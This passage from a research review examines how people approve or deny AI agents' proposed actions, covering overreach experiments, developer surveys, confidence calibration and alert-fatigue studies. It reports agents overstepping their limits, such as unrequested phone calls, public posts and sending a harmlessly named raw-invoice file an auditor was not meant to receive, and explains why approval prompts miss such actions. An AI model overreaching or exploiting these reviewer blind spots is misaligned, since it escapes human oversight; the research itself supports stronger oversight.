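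Most of the rules only postponed the decision, because participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140. As a result, 199 of the group's 245 overreaching actions came back to them as prompts, and they approved 133. Another 15 ran automatically under "allow" rules, so participants had approved 90% of the 148 overreaching actions that ran at a prompt.

This group may have said yes so often partly because people who would have refused an action had chosen "never" for that category, which left more willing people to answer the prompts. That can't be the whole explanation, because the 39.6% already includes everything that "never" rules blocked. Some participants also approved actions, such as reading private messages, that they had said before the task an assistant should never take without being asked. They received prompts for such actions in 56 cases and approved 24. Yan can't say whether they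 had reconsidered or had just stopped caring.

Reviewers sometimes notice overreach and approve it anyway. Among people who decided on every action, 30 of 34 let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, but only 7 of 34 let it post publicly that they were travelling. Many of the 30 probably recognised that nobody had asked for the phone call but didn't mind it. Yan labels overreach according to the assigned task, so the blocking rate doesn't separate people who missed it from people who didn't object to it. Participants might have objected more if the money and messages had been their own.

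### What practitioners say they check

In August and September 2026, Wu, Wermke and colleagues asked 203 developers who use coding agents for work how often they approved seven types of action without close review (*From Delegation to Action Approval*, 2026). Overall, 64% did so often for at least one type. The share for each type ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or outside services.

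Developers who said they reviewed code carefully were not much more careful about approving actions than other developers. Of the 105 who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others. A gap that small could easily be chance. Approving an action is a different task from reviewing code, which a developer can come back to later. An approval prompt interrupts other work, and the developer has to predict what the action will do. Some of an action's effects, such as a leaked password, may never show up in the code.

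Knowing about the dangers didn't seem to make developers review actions more closely either. Among those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how long and how often people had used agents, which matters because heavy users might both hear of more problems and approve more prompts. Another possible explanation is that experienced users rely less on prompts and more on watching the agent, since 57% of the whole sample said they monitor its output and step in when necessary.

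Approving an action without close review can be reasonable. A developer who has seen the same test command forty times has little reason to study it again.

Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permission requests. They could choose more than one description of what they do:

| What people say they do with a request | Share |
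|---|---|
| Read it carefully | 47.7% |
| Skim it | 33.6% |
| Check the file it names | 31.8% |
| Look at the command or title | 25.2% |
| Approve by default | 20.6% |

Among respondents, 76.6% said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% said they do so when a request is unexpected. Both habits seem sensible, but they depend on the danger being visible in the prompt, and it may not be when a command runs a script. A third of respondents also said they had become less careful over time.

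What reviewers say about how carefully they read requests is a poor guide to which reviewers are careful. In the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, programmers rated how thoroughly they had checked the agent's work. They rated themselves higher on tasks where they had spent longer than usual, but those who rated themselves higher overall had not reliably spent more time or run more checks than the others.

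### How sure people are when they approve

Very little of this evidence concerns confidence. Anthropic's account of its experiment contains no confidence ratings. Yan asked participants only once, at the end, whether they had often been unsure of making the right choice. Their answers didn't differ reliably between the three designs, and people reported feeling highly in control in all of them, including the one that let most of the overreach through. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 73.0% of respondents believed that they fully understood how their agent behaved, but 62.6% had doubted whether an agent was really doing what it claimed. Neither answer was about a specific decision that could be judged right or wrong.

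A few researchers have recorded participants' confidence, including a Microsoft team that studied people looking for errors in an agent's record of its work. The experiment that most closely resembles answering an approval prompt is in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026). In it, 80 volunteers each approved or denied 12 proposed actions, half of which broke the user's instructions. In one example, the user wants an auditor to receive only summary totals, but the agent asks to send a harmlessly named file it built from the raw invoices. A typical approval prompt would not reveal the problem.

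Each volunteer used one of four displays. The simplest showed a short description of the action, and the others added information. The last column of the table gives the uncertainty term, which here is the score for always stating the group's average accuracy as one's confidence. It is calculated from the accuracy figures, assuming that volunteers reported how confident they were that their decision was right.

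| What the prompt showed | Harmful actions approved | Right decisions | Brier score | Score for constant confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 68.3% | 0.210 | 0.216 |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 73.3% | 0.187 | 0.196 |
| Details, user's instructions and full log | 32.5% | 77.5% | 0.164 | 0.174 |
| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 80.8% | 0.143 | 0.155 |

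People approved more than half of the harmful actions when they saw an ordinary short prompt. They caught more as the display improved, but they also became slightly more likely to refuse harmless actions. Only 20 people used each display, and the difference between the last two displays could be due to chance.

The Brier score for volunteers' confidence fell from 0.164 with the full log to 0.143 with the last display. Hossain and colleagues describe this as better calibration, but nearly all of the fall comes from volunteers being right more often, which would have lowered the score almost as much if their confidence had never varied. In every group, the volunteers' actual confidence scored only about 0.01 better than constant confidence would have. The Brier score alone can't show whether their confidence hardly distinguished good decisions from bad ones, or did distinguish them but was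 too high or too low.

Reviewers may be overconfident. Programmers studied by Dissanayake and colleagues handed over code with a hidden defect in 43 cases, and in 34 of them they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. But they were judging finished work that had passed its visible checks, which is more reassuring than a command on its own.

Nobody knows how sure the 910 testers were when they approved Anthropic's dangerous command. Sending doubtful cases to a second person might have stopped some of those commands if many testers had doubts, but nearly all would still have gone through if the testers felt certain or hadn't read the prompt.

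## Whether confidence tracks correctness, and whether training helps

Few researchers have recorded how sure people feel when they approve an agent's action, but medical researchers have long asked doctors how sure they are of a diagnosis. Both judgements rest on incomplete information, and doctors and reviewers often never learn whether they were right.

### Doctors on easy and hard cases

In one experiment, 118 general internists in the United States diagnosed four written cases, two easier and two harder. Each case unfolded in four stages, from the patient's history to the definitive test results. After each stage, the doctors listed up to three possible diagnoses and rated their confidence from 0 to 10. They got 55.3% of the easier cases right and 5.8% of the harder ones, yet their average confidence fell only from 7.2 to 6.4.

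A confidence rating of 6.4 out of 10 is too high for an accuracy of 6%, even though the rating isn't a stated probability. The doctors asked for more reference materials on the harder cases, so they did notice some difference. But the more confident doctors requested fewer additional tests, and more tests might have shown them that they were wrong.

Other professions show a similar pattern. *Exploring confidence in recognizing oral cancer among dentists and dental students* covers seven cases of mouth lesions. *Effect of Intolerance of Uncertainty and Resource Consumption on Therapeutic Strategies* covers 127 physiotherapists who judged three cases of back pain. The table puts all confidence ratings on a scale from 0 to 100.

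| Group | Cases | Right diagnoses | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internists | Two easier | 55% | 72 |
| Internists | Two harder | 6% | 64 |
| Dentists and students | Lesion most often diagnosed correctly | 70% | 72 |
| Dentists and students | Lesion least often diagnosed correctly | 35% | 63 |
| Physiotherapists | Easy | 94% | 76 |
| Physiotherapists | Medium | 44% | 62 |
| Physiotherapists | Difficult | 42% | 63 |

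The physiotherapists' figures in the accuracy column are based on the assumption that the most popular diagnosis was right. On the medium and difficult cases, no other diagnosis was chosen by more than 22% of them, so they were overconfident whichever diagnosis was right.

Aiyer, Higham and Yeung, in *Confidence and Certainty in Medical Diagnoses within Acute Healthcare*, reviewed 77 studies and found little evidence that clinicians' confidence matches their accuracy, however experienced they are. Clinicians were overconfident in some studies and underconfident in others. Experienced clinicians do seem better, though, at recognising a complex case and lowering their confidence. Most of the studies used written cases, which may not show how people behave at work. In one comparison, nurses were less accurate and less confident in a realistic simulation than on paper.

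Some results are more encouraging. *Periodontal precision* tested 309 people, mostly dentists and dental students, on gum disease, and those who were more accurate tended to be more confident (r = 0.36). This correlation compares people with each other, so it could help a clinic decide whose opinion to trust, but it doesn't show whether any one dentist felt less sure of the diagnoses that were wrong. Even for comparing people, the correlation is modest, since confidence accounts for only about 13% of the variation in accuracy. The share was 3% for the hospital residents in *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy*.

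Those residents wanted to consult another resource in 59% of the cases they got right and 68% of the cases they got wrong, a difference small enough to be chance. But they rated the cases they got wrong as clearly more complex and effortful. *Impact of Diagnostic Confidence, Perceived Difficulty, and Clinical Experience* reports a similar pattern in doctors looking for melanoma, whose accuracy didn't seem to follow their confidence but roughly followed how difficult they found each case. Two studies are limited evidence, but asking "How hard was this to judge?" may reveal doubts that asking "How sure are you?" would not. Both questions would be easy to try on an approval prompt.

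### The hard-easy effect

The physiotherapists were about 19 percentage points underconfident on the easy case and about 20 points overconfident on the other two. Psychologists call this pattern the hard-easy effect and have found it in many kinds of task. They disagree about how much of it comes from faulty judgement and how much from the way researchers sort and average the answers.

The effect can appear in someone who is calibrated, such as Ben, the imaginary reviewer who is right on 70 of 100 decisions and always says he is 70% sure. Suppose he gets 45 of 50 easy decisions right and 25 of 50 hard ones. When a researcher sorts his decisions by difficulty, Ben looks 20 points underconfident on the easy ones and 20 points overconfident on the hard ones. This happens because he can't tell which decisions are hard, not because he is generally overconfident or underconfident.

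Luck can also make high scorers look somewhat underconfident and low scorers somewhat overconfident, even if they all know exactly how good they are. Staal, Katarya and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of performance and information feedback on medical interns' confidence–accuracy calibration*, tested 116 Dutch medical interns on ten chest X-rays. The best-scoring quarter got at least 80% right but rated their confidence at only 6.8 out of 10, while the worst-scoring quarter got at most 40% right and rated theirs at 5.4. With only ten X-rays, some interns reached the top group partly through lucky guesses, which raised their scores but not their confidence. Unlucky guesses likewise helped put some interns in the bottom group.

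The ends of the scale also limit which errors people can make. Someone who is always right can only err towards underconfidence, while someone guessing between two answers on a scale from 50% to 100% can only err towards overconfidence. Staal and colleagues add that people tend to answer near the middle of a scale, which also makes their confidence vary less than their accuracy.

Researchers can remove some of these problems by deciding in advance which cases are difficult. Staal and colleagues had three experts diagnose each X-ray and called it difficult if one of them got it wrong. The interns were right on 65% of the easy X-rays and 40% of the difficult ones, but their confidence fell only from 6.3 to 5.4. Statistical artefacts can't explain away the internists' results either, because a doctor who answered "5 out of 10" out of habit would still be far too confident at an accuracy of 6%.

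The dispute matters more to psychologists who want to explain human judgement than to a company that wants to know which approvals deserve a second look. Ben's flat 70% doesn't help the company pick them out, whatever its cause. Hard cases in approval work often look ordinary, like sending the harmlessly named file of raw invoices, so a reviewer may feel no less sure about them.

### Judging a system that is usually right

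The doctors in these studies formed their opinions from scratch, but a reviewer of AI actions starts with a proposal from a system that is usually right. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested how such a starting point affects people's judgement. Its experiments used models of the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generation, which are far weaker than current ones.

In Study 1, 192 people each answered four questions with two possible answers. The topics were contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language, so most participants knew little about them. Participants first stated a probability for each answer unaided. They then questioned GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked and stated their probabilities again. The instructions said that the model was right most of the time but not always. When asked directly beforehand, the model had answered exactly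 three of each participant's four questions correctly.

Participants were right 55% of the time on their own and 71% of the time after talking to the model (95% confidence interval 68% to 74%). They would have been right 75% of the time if they had accepted all of the model's original answers.

Counting the two kinds of error shows why. Participants saw 192 questions that the model had got wrong, and they answered 72 of these correctly. Since they scored 71% overall, they must also have rejected about 100 of the model's 576 right answers. As reviewers, they would have had a catch rate of 37.5% and a false rejection rate of about 18%, which gives a d′ of about 0.6. Even this may overstate their skill, because in 20 of the 72 cases the model gave the right answer during the conversation. In 40 others, participants got the model to contradict itself or pieced together the right answer from several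 lines of questioning. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions would work poorly against a model whose mistakes are consistent.

Participants' confidence in the model's answer rose more when the answer was right than when it was wrong, but the difference was too small. For someone who began at 50%, the average shift would have raised confidence to about 82% when the answer was right and 69% when it was wrong.

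Before questioning the model, half the participants read arguments it had written for both answers. They moved less towards the model's answer and did better when it was wrong. Their overall accuracy was 73%, against 69% for the others, but the difference wasn't reliable. Their Brier score was worse, at 0.376 against 0.329.

By the formula used for reviewers A and B, both scores would be worse than the 0.25 that anyone gets by always saying 50%. They would also be hard to reconcile with the accuracy figures. If people are wrong on 27% of questions, those errors add at most 0.27 to the score, even if people are certain of every wrong answer, and the rest would have to come from surprisingly low confidence in right answers. Recchia and colleagues probably added up the squared errors for both possible answers, as Brier's original formula does, which doubles the score on a two-choice question.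 Halving the scores gives about 0.188 for the group that saw both arguments and 0.165 for the other group. Someone who always gave the model's original answer a 75% chance would score 0.1875.

The people who were better at overruling the model's mistakes had the worse Brier score. Recchia and colleagues explain that the other group trusted the model more, and the model was right on three questions out of four.

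### More research, more confidence

Participants in Study 1 spent about seven minutes on each question and couldn't look anything up. For Study 2, Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 similar questions over several weeks. For each question, the freelancers stated a probability, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, stated a new probability, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes before giving a final probability. GPT-4 was again right 75% of the time. Half the freelancers also received a checklist written by GPT-4.

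The freelancers' research made them more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones. Recchia and colleagues plot this rise without stating its size. It persisted in a second wave of the study that paid $15 for every right answer. Still, between the freelancers' first and last probability estimates, the odds they gave GPT-4's answer grew by roughly twice as large a factor when it was right as when it was wrong. But on questions where GPT-4 had misled them, 20 minutes of checking tended to make their judgments worse.

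Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, people's tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports what they already believe. The answers themselves may also contribute, because a wrong answer can contain many true statements, and someone who checks them one by one will keep finding support for it. A developer could make the same mistake by confirming that a command does what the agent described without asking whether anyone wanted it done.

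The list of things to check didn't improve final accuracy, which was 73% with the list and 74% without it. In the first wave, the people who had the list did slightly worse. Experts judged that only about 40% of the suggested questions were likely to help a non-expert.

Ten other people answered the same questions using only web search. They also averaged 73%, but their scores varied far more. Two scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who saw GPT-4's answers, while two others scored 50% and 58%. Nearly everyone who saw the model's answers scored close to the model's 75%. This suggests that many of them deferred to the model, which protected the weakest researchers and may have held back the strongest, though ten people are too few to be sure.

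*Metacognition and diagnostic decision-making* describes a similar pattern among clinicians. In a classic experiment by the psychologist Stuart Oskamp, clinicians judged a single patient in stages and received more information at each one. Their confidence rose substantially, but their accuracy improved only modestly. A reviewer who has spent ten minutes checking may likewise feel surer because of the time spent, regardless of what they found.

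### Suggestions that people accept and feel sure about

A model's suggestion can raise people's confidence even when they do no research. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) asked crowdworkers to label quotes from community discussions with themes such as "mistrust or skepticism" about vaccines. Some worked alone, while others saw labels suggested by GPT-4 or Llama 3.1. The preregistered experiment had 350 annotators according to the published abstract, but 410 according to another version of the paper.

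Five people labelled each quote, and a label counted if at least three chose it. In the main dataset, people who worked alone chose 40% of the labels that GPT-4 would have suggested. People who saw the suggestions chose 81% to 87% of them, depending on how the screen displayed them. The suggestions also changed what the data appeared to show. The theme "basing decisions on data" applied to 4 of the 200 quotes when people worked alone and to 19 when they saw suggestions as text.

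People who saw the model's suggestions reported more confidence in their answers and a better understanding of the task than people who didn't. They didn't work faster, and they failed simple test questions at about the same rate, so carelessness doesn't seem to explain why they agreed with the model so often.

We can't tell whether their extra confidence was justified, because these labels have no agreed right answer and GPT-4's choices may sometimes have been better than the crowd's. Schroeder and colleagues also asked about confidence only once, at the end. Still, if several reviewers have seen the same AI recommendation and all feel sure, their agreement is much weaker evidence than if each had decided alone. All five annotators agreed with a GPT-4 suggestion 8% of the time without seeing it and 38% of the time when the screen had already highlighted it.

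### Training people to know when they are right

Telling people not to be overconfident doesn't seem to work, but feedback is more promising. *Effects of deliberate reflection on diagnostic accuracy, confidence and diagnostic calibration* cites an older review in which the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff found that warnings, rewards and clear instructions did little to reduce overconfidence.

The interns studied by Staal and colleagues practised on 20 other X-rays before their test. One group got no feedback, another learned whether each diagnosis was right, and a third also saw an explanation of the correct diagnosis.

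| Feedback during practice | Right on the test | Average confidence | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 57 | +8 points |
| Right or wrong | 65% | 64 | −1 point |
| Right or wrong, with explanation | 68% | 64 | −4 points |

Feedback removed the overconfidence, but mostly by making the interns better at reading X-rays. Their confidence rose by about 6 points and their accuracy by 16 to 19. Staal and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the interns also became better at judging their own accuracy.

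A separate measure of calibration compared interns' average confidence with their average accuracy. By this measure, feedback helped on easy X-rays but made no difference on difficult ones. However, the test contained only two difficult X-rays, so each intern could score only 0%, 50% or 100% on them. With such crude scores, a real improvement could easily have gone unnoticed.

In 2024, Ma and colleagues asked whether better calibration would also change how people use AI advice. They ran three studies in which people used details such as a person's age, education and job to predict whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year.

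In the first study, 94 people each made 20 predictions about incomes, rated their confidence, saw a simple AI model's prediction and gave a final answer. The model was right on 15 of the 20. People whose initial confidence was poorly calibrated were more likely to give a wrong final answer, both when the AI was right (ρ = 0.40) and when it was wrong (ρ = 0.34). Someone who is bad at predicting incomes will tend to have poor calibration and give wrong final answers in both situations, which weakens the support these correlations give to calibration training.

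The second study compared three ways of improving calibration, with 241 people and no AI advice.

| Method | What people did | Calibration error | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Considering the opposite | Named details that favoured the other answer, and the likeliest reason they might be wrong | Lower than with no method | More mental effort, and a process that felt more complex |
| Betting | Staked up to 10 coins on each prediction | No reliable difference | No measured increase in effort |
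| Feedback | Made 20 extra predictions, saw the answers, and saw how their past confidence compared with their accuracy | Lower than with no method | A longer session, and a supply of cases with known answers |

All three methods also made people more accurate. The failure of betting may not generalize to larger stakes, since 200 coins were worth $1 and the largest bet was only five cents. Feedback came with 20 extra practice cases, so some of its benefit was probably ordinary learning.

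People who used no method to improve their calibration were the worst calibrated of any group, but they rated their own confidence as more appropriate than people who considered the opposite or received feedback rated theirs. Asking reviewers whether they are well calibrated is therefore unlikely to identify the ones who need training.

For the third study, Ma and colleagues chose feedback because it had worked without making the task feel harder. They gave it to 57 people, gave no training to another 60, and then let everyone use the AI model's predictions, along with the model's own confidence. The trained group was better calibrated and more accurate, both before and after seeing the AI's advice. They also showed less under-reliance, which Ma and colleagues define as making a mistake when the AI was right, but over-reliance did not fall significantly.

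The opposite result would be more useful for reviewing agent actions. Fewer mistakes when the AI is right would mean fewer needless rejections, but the serious danger is approving a harmful action. However, the experiment was less likely to detect a fall in over-reliance, because each person saw only five wrong AI predictions.

When trained people disagreed with the AI, they more often went with whichever of the two was more confident. This works if the AI's confidence is a good guide to whether it is right. But when the AI was confident and wrong, or right but unsure, the trained group made more mistakes than the untrained one. Coding agents usually propose commands without stating any doubt, so a reviewer who has learned to defer to the more confident party could approve more of the agent's mistakes.

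Another small experiment gives little reason to think that prompting people to judge the AI is enough. *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems* compared ten physicians who had to assess an AI system's diagnoses with ten who did not. Those who assessed the AI were right in 41.5% of cases and the others in 46%, with no significant difference. The first group judged the AI's output correctly 61.5% of the time, so being asked to assess it did not make them reliable at doing so. That skill matters, because they reached the right diagnosis in 54.5% of cases when they had judged the output correctly and 20.8% when they had not.

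### Carrying the results over to approval prompts

Some of these results probably understate what reviewers can do. Recchia and colleagues chose subjects that their participants knew little about, while a developer often knows the project and always has some idea of what they asked the agent to do. *Effects of deliberate reflection on diagnostic accuracy, confidence and diagnostic calibration*, a dermatology study, concludes that people need much the same knowledge to judge a case and to judge their own answer, so a developer's knowledge should improve their calibration as well as their accuracy. This advantage shrinks when the agent works in a part of the system that the developer has never touched.

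In other ways, approval work is harder. The freelancers had 20 minutes for each question, while people deciding on an imaginary assistant's actions took about eight seconds. Approval prompts also give very poor feedback. Staal and colleagues point out that clinicians often take silence as a sign that they were right. A developer who approves a command and sees no error message may do the same, even if the command copied a password somewhere insecure. After a thousand approvals, someone could then be much more confident without having learned anything about harmful actions.

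Considering the opposite is the easiest method to add to an approval prompt among those that Ma and colleagues tested. The reviewer would have to name the most likely way the action could go wrong before approving it. Because this takes extra effort, they recommend the method for high-stakes decisions and not for quick ones. A developer might tolerate it before a change to a production database, but probably not before every shell command.

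Feedback training would need seeded tests, because ordinary work contains too few harmful actions to learn from. But adding harmful actions makes harm more common in practice than in real work, so the probabilities reviewers learn would be too high for a real queue. Suppose a quarter of the practice actions are harmful, and reviewers correctly learn that one kind of suspicious command is harmful half the time. In a real queue where 1% of actions are harmful, that kind of command would be harmful only about 3% of the time, assuming harmful and acceptable actions each look the same as they did in practice. Reviewers who kept saying "50%" would greatly overestimate the chance of harm, so they would need to know the real base rate and practise adjusting for it.

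## How alert volume and the rarity of harm affect reviewers

People use "alert rate" for at least three quantities: how many alerts arrive, how many repeat an earlier alert, and what share point to real harm (the base rate). Suppose a developer answers 100 prompts in an afternoon, of which 60 are for the same test command and one is harmful. If the developer allows the test command in advance, the number of prompts falls to 40, the repetition disappears, and the base rate rises from 1% to 2.5%. Because a single settings change can alter all three quantities, records of ordinary work rarely show which one affected people's behaviour.

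Researchers use the term alert fatigue when people who receive many alerts respond to fewer of them. People may respond less because they are tired, but also because harm is rare, in which case responding less can be the right thing to do.

### The best threshold when harm is rare

If approving a harmful action costs k times as much as rejecting an acceptable one, the cheapest policy is to reject whenever the probability of harm exceeds 1/(1 + k). That probability depends both on what the reviewer sees in the prompt and on how common harm is in the queue:

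odds of harm = p / (1 − p) × L

Here p is the base rate. L is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often harmful actions give this impression than acceptable ones do. A probability above 1/(1 + k) is the same as odds above 1/k, so the reviewer should reject when

L > (1 − p) / (p × k)

The right-hand side grows as harm becomes rarer, so the reviewer needs stronger evidence. Under the bell-curve model behind d′ and c, the best threshold and the resulting rates are

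c = ln[(1 − p) / (p × k)] / d′

catch rate = Φ(d′/2 − c)

false rejection rate = Φ(−d′/2 − c)

The function Φ, the inverse of z, converts standard deviations back into a proportion. The table applies the formulas to a reviewer with a d′ of 2, which is fairly good.

| Base rate | Cost of a miss, in false rejections | Best c | Catch rate | False rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0 | 84.1% | 15.9% |
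| 10% | 1 | 1.10 | 46.1% | 1.8% |
| 1% | 1 | 2.30 | 9.7% | 0.05% |
| 1% | 50 | 0.34 | 74.5% | 9.0% |
| 0.1% | 50 | 1.50 | 30.9% | 0.6% |

When a miss and a false rejection are equally bad, the catch rate at the best threshold falls from 84% to about 10% as the base rate falls from 50% to 1%, even though the reviewer is equally skilled and attentive in both queues. In 10,000 actions with 100 harmful ones, the 10% threshold produces far fewer total errors than the 84% threshold, with about 5 false rejections and 90 misses compared with about 1,570 false rejections and 16 misses.

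Most people would say that deleting a production database is worse than refusing a harmless command. If a miss is treated as 50 times as bad as a false rejection, the optimal catch rate at a 1% base rate returns to about 75%, with about twelve false rejections for every harmful action caught. With the same weighting, the optimal policy for a less skilled reviewer, with a d′ of 1, catches only 43% of harmful actions and rejects 12% of acceptable ones.

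A low catch rate can therefore come from a shifted threshold as well as from inattention. The shifted threshold may still be a mistake if the reviewer misjudges how much harm each kind of error does. A developer is delayed by every needless refusal, but a leaked password may mostly harm someone else, so the developer's k may be much lower than the company's.

### People miss rare targets more often

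Psychologists have tested the effect of rarity mainly with visual search, in which people look for a target among other objects. In an influential 2005 experiment, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues used an artificial baggage-screening task. When targets appeared in 1% of images instead of 50%, people missed about four times as large a share of them, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*.

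Later experiments suggest that this happens mostly because people change their threshold for reporting a target. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared a condition where targets were rare, appearing in 1% to 30% of trials, with one where they appeared in about half. People needed much more evidence to report a target when targets were rare, and their threshold shifted by about 1.8 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 1.46 to 2.14). Their ability to distinguish targets from non-targets (sensitivity, or d′) did not change reliably. The shift increased with the difference in base rates, and professionals such as radiologists and airport screeners did not differ reliably from novices.

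The true shift may be smaller than 1.8, because the small studies tended to report the largest effects. Caruso and colleagues also found roughly 140 eligible comparisons but could get usable data for fewer than half.

*If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) describes a hospital experiment that comes closer to real reviewing. Over nine months, the researchers inserted 100 breast X-rays, half of which showed cancer, into the normal work of 14 radiologists. This raised the share of cancers in the queue only from about 0.3% to about 1%, and no radiologist reported recognising an inserted case. Nine months after that phase ended, six of the radiologists read all 100 X-rays in one laboratory session. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the published error rates.

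| Setting | Base rate | Cancers missed | Normal cases reported as abnormal | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal work | About 1% | 30% | 20% | 1.4 | 0.16 |
| Laboratory | 50% | 12% | 27% | 1.8 | −0.28 |

Radiologists missed 15 cancers in normal work, including seven that all six laboratory readers found, so those seven were visible. When cancer was rare, the radiologists missed a larger share of cancers and raised fewer false alarms. A shifted threshold would produce this pattern, although the difference in false alarms could be due to chance. The lower d′ could also be due to chance, or to some cases getting less attention in a busy clinic.

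The radiologists' threshold moved in the direction the formula above predicts, but only by about 0.44. At their level of skill, the predicted shift was nearly 3, assuming they weighed each kind of error the same in both settings. They may have treated a missed cancer as far more serious in a real patient than in a laboratory, which would offset much of the effect of rarity. People may also adjust less than the formula requires.

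Any particular kind of harm is rarer than harm in general. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players searched for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, though some of the rarest items may also have been harder to see. Similarly, a developer who rejects risky deletions several times a week could still miss a command that sends a password to a stranger if such a command appears only once a year.

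### Rarity can also make people stricter

*Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018) reported the opposite result from a different kind of experiment. Students saw 1,000 dots ranging from very purple to very blue and judged whether each one was blue. After 200 dots, blue ones became rarer for some of the students. By the end, those students were calling dots blue that they had earlier called purple. The effect persisted when the researchers told people that blue dots would become rarer, and when they paid people to keep their standard constant.

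The task in the last of the seven studies is the most similar to approving an agent's actions. Participants played members of an ethics board and decided whether researchers could carry out each of 240 proposed studies. When clearly unethical proposals became rare, participants rejected more of the ambiguous ones. If reviewers of AI agents behaved this way, they would refuse more of an agent's harmless actions as its behavior improved.

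Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) tried to reconcile the two results and found that the effect of rarity depended on feedback. Rare targets made people more reluctant to report one when they learned after each answer whether they had been right, but more willing when they got no feedback. Caruso and colleagues suggest that feedback teaches people how rare targets are, while people without it may notice that they keep answering "no" and begin to doubt their own standard.

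Experiments with medical images only partly repeat this pattern. In *How one block of trials influences the next*, a large group of online volunteers judged pictures of skin lesions. With feedback, they were more reluctant to report disease when it was rare. Without feedback, the effect reversed slightly, but not by a statistically significant amount. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* tested experts and novices on telling cancerous blood cells from normal ones. According to Caruso and colleagues, with feedback, both groups were more reluctant to report cancerous cells when these were rare, and neither shifted significantly without it.

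Across all the search experiments, feedback after every trial increased the threshold shift by about 0.97 standard deviations. Caruso and colleagues conclude that laboratory studies with constant feedback may exaggerate how many rare targets people miss at work. *When experience does not promote expertise*, a study of people who check identity documents, points out that such feedback is impossible in real screening because nobody would need the screener if someone already knew the right answer.

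Approval prompts fall somewhere between these conditions. Nobody tells developers whether their decisions were right, but if they take the absence of an error message as a sign that they were, hundreds of approvals will work much like trial-by-trial feedback that harm is rare. This would make reviewers more likely to approve, though no experiment described here tested it on agent prompts.

### Telling a shifted threshold from inattention

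Some misses come from inattention. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) analysed 60 people who each searched 1,420 displays for a letter T among Ls. The T appeared in 10% of displays for some people and 50% for others. After a quarter of the displays, the researchers asked whether the participant had been thinking about the search or about something else.

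People missed more targets when their minds had wandered, and on displays that contained a target, their minds wandered more when targets were rare. In most of the statistical comparisons, how often targets appeared added little to a model that already included mind wandering. Dewis and colleagues did not expect so strong a result. They conclude that rarity probably also has some direct effect, because the competing models often fitted almost equally well and years of earlier work would otherwise be hard to explain.

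The experiment gave participants no feedback. The threshold shift is weakest without feedback, so the design favored inattention as an explanation. Participants also gave each answer before reporting whether their minds had wandered, and those who felt unsure of an answer might have been more willing to admit that they had. The frequent questions about attention may also have kept participants more attentive than usual, in which case the experiment understates the problem.

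A company could distinguish between the two explanations by checking the false rejection rate. Suppose a reviewer with a d′ of 2 starts with a threshold midway between the two curves, and the catch rate later falls to 34%. The reviewer could be reading every prompt but demanding more evidence before rejecting one, or approving 60% of prompts unread and judging the rest as before.

| What the reviewer does | Catch rate | False rejection rate | Apparent d′ |
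|---|---|---|---|
| Reads everything, original threshold | 84% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Reads everything, demands more evidence | 34% | 0.8% | 2.0 |
| Reads 40% of prompts, approves the rest | 34% | 6% | 1.1 |

Approving actions without reading them lowers a reviewer's measured sensitivity (d′), but a shift in the reviewer's threshold does not. Across the search experiments, d′ did not reliably fall, which suggests that inattention was not the main cause of misses in most of them, though individual studies varied considerably. We can't use d′ to explain why the catch rate of Anthropic's testers was 17% early in a session and 5% late in one, because their false rejection rate is unknown.

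Shorter shifts or fewer interruptions may restore a tired reviewer's attention, but they won't help a rested reviewer who has correctly learned that harm is rare and wrongly assumes that a miss does little harm. That reviewer needs to know how serious the company considers a miss.

Expecting little harm may also make people look less carefully. In *The effect of abnormality-prevalence expectation on expert observer performance and visual search*, researchers told radiologists how many abnormal images to expect in a set. When radiologists expected more, they spent longer on each image and looked at more points on it. Their accuracy did not change significantly. Looking longer might matter more for a long script, where a reader who stops early would miss a dangerous line near the end.

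### More alerts, and the same alerts again

Research on vigilance, the ability to keep watching for rare signals, gives a reason to worry about volume as well. *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time* explains that people's sensitivity to a signal declines during a session. The decline is steeper when events arrive quickly, when the task strains memory, and when the signal is hard to notice. Researchers first observed it in radar operators during the Second World War, over 30-minute sessions.

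Hospitals and clinics have much larger records of how people respond to alerts. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) covers 112 primary care clinicians at a network of health centres in and around New York. They received almost 1.6 million alerts from January 2010 to June 2013. About 1.27 million were reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and the rest were warnings about drug interactions and allergies. The typical clinician accepted 19% of the reminders and almost none of the drug warnings.

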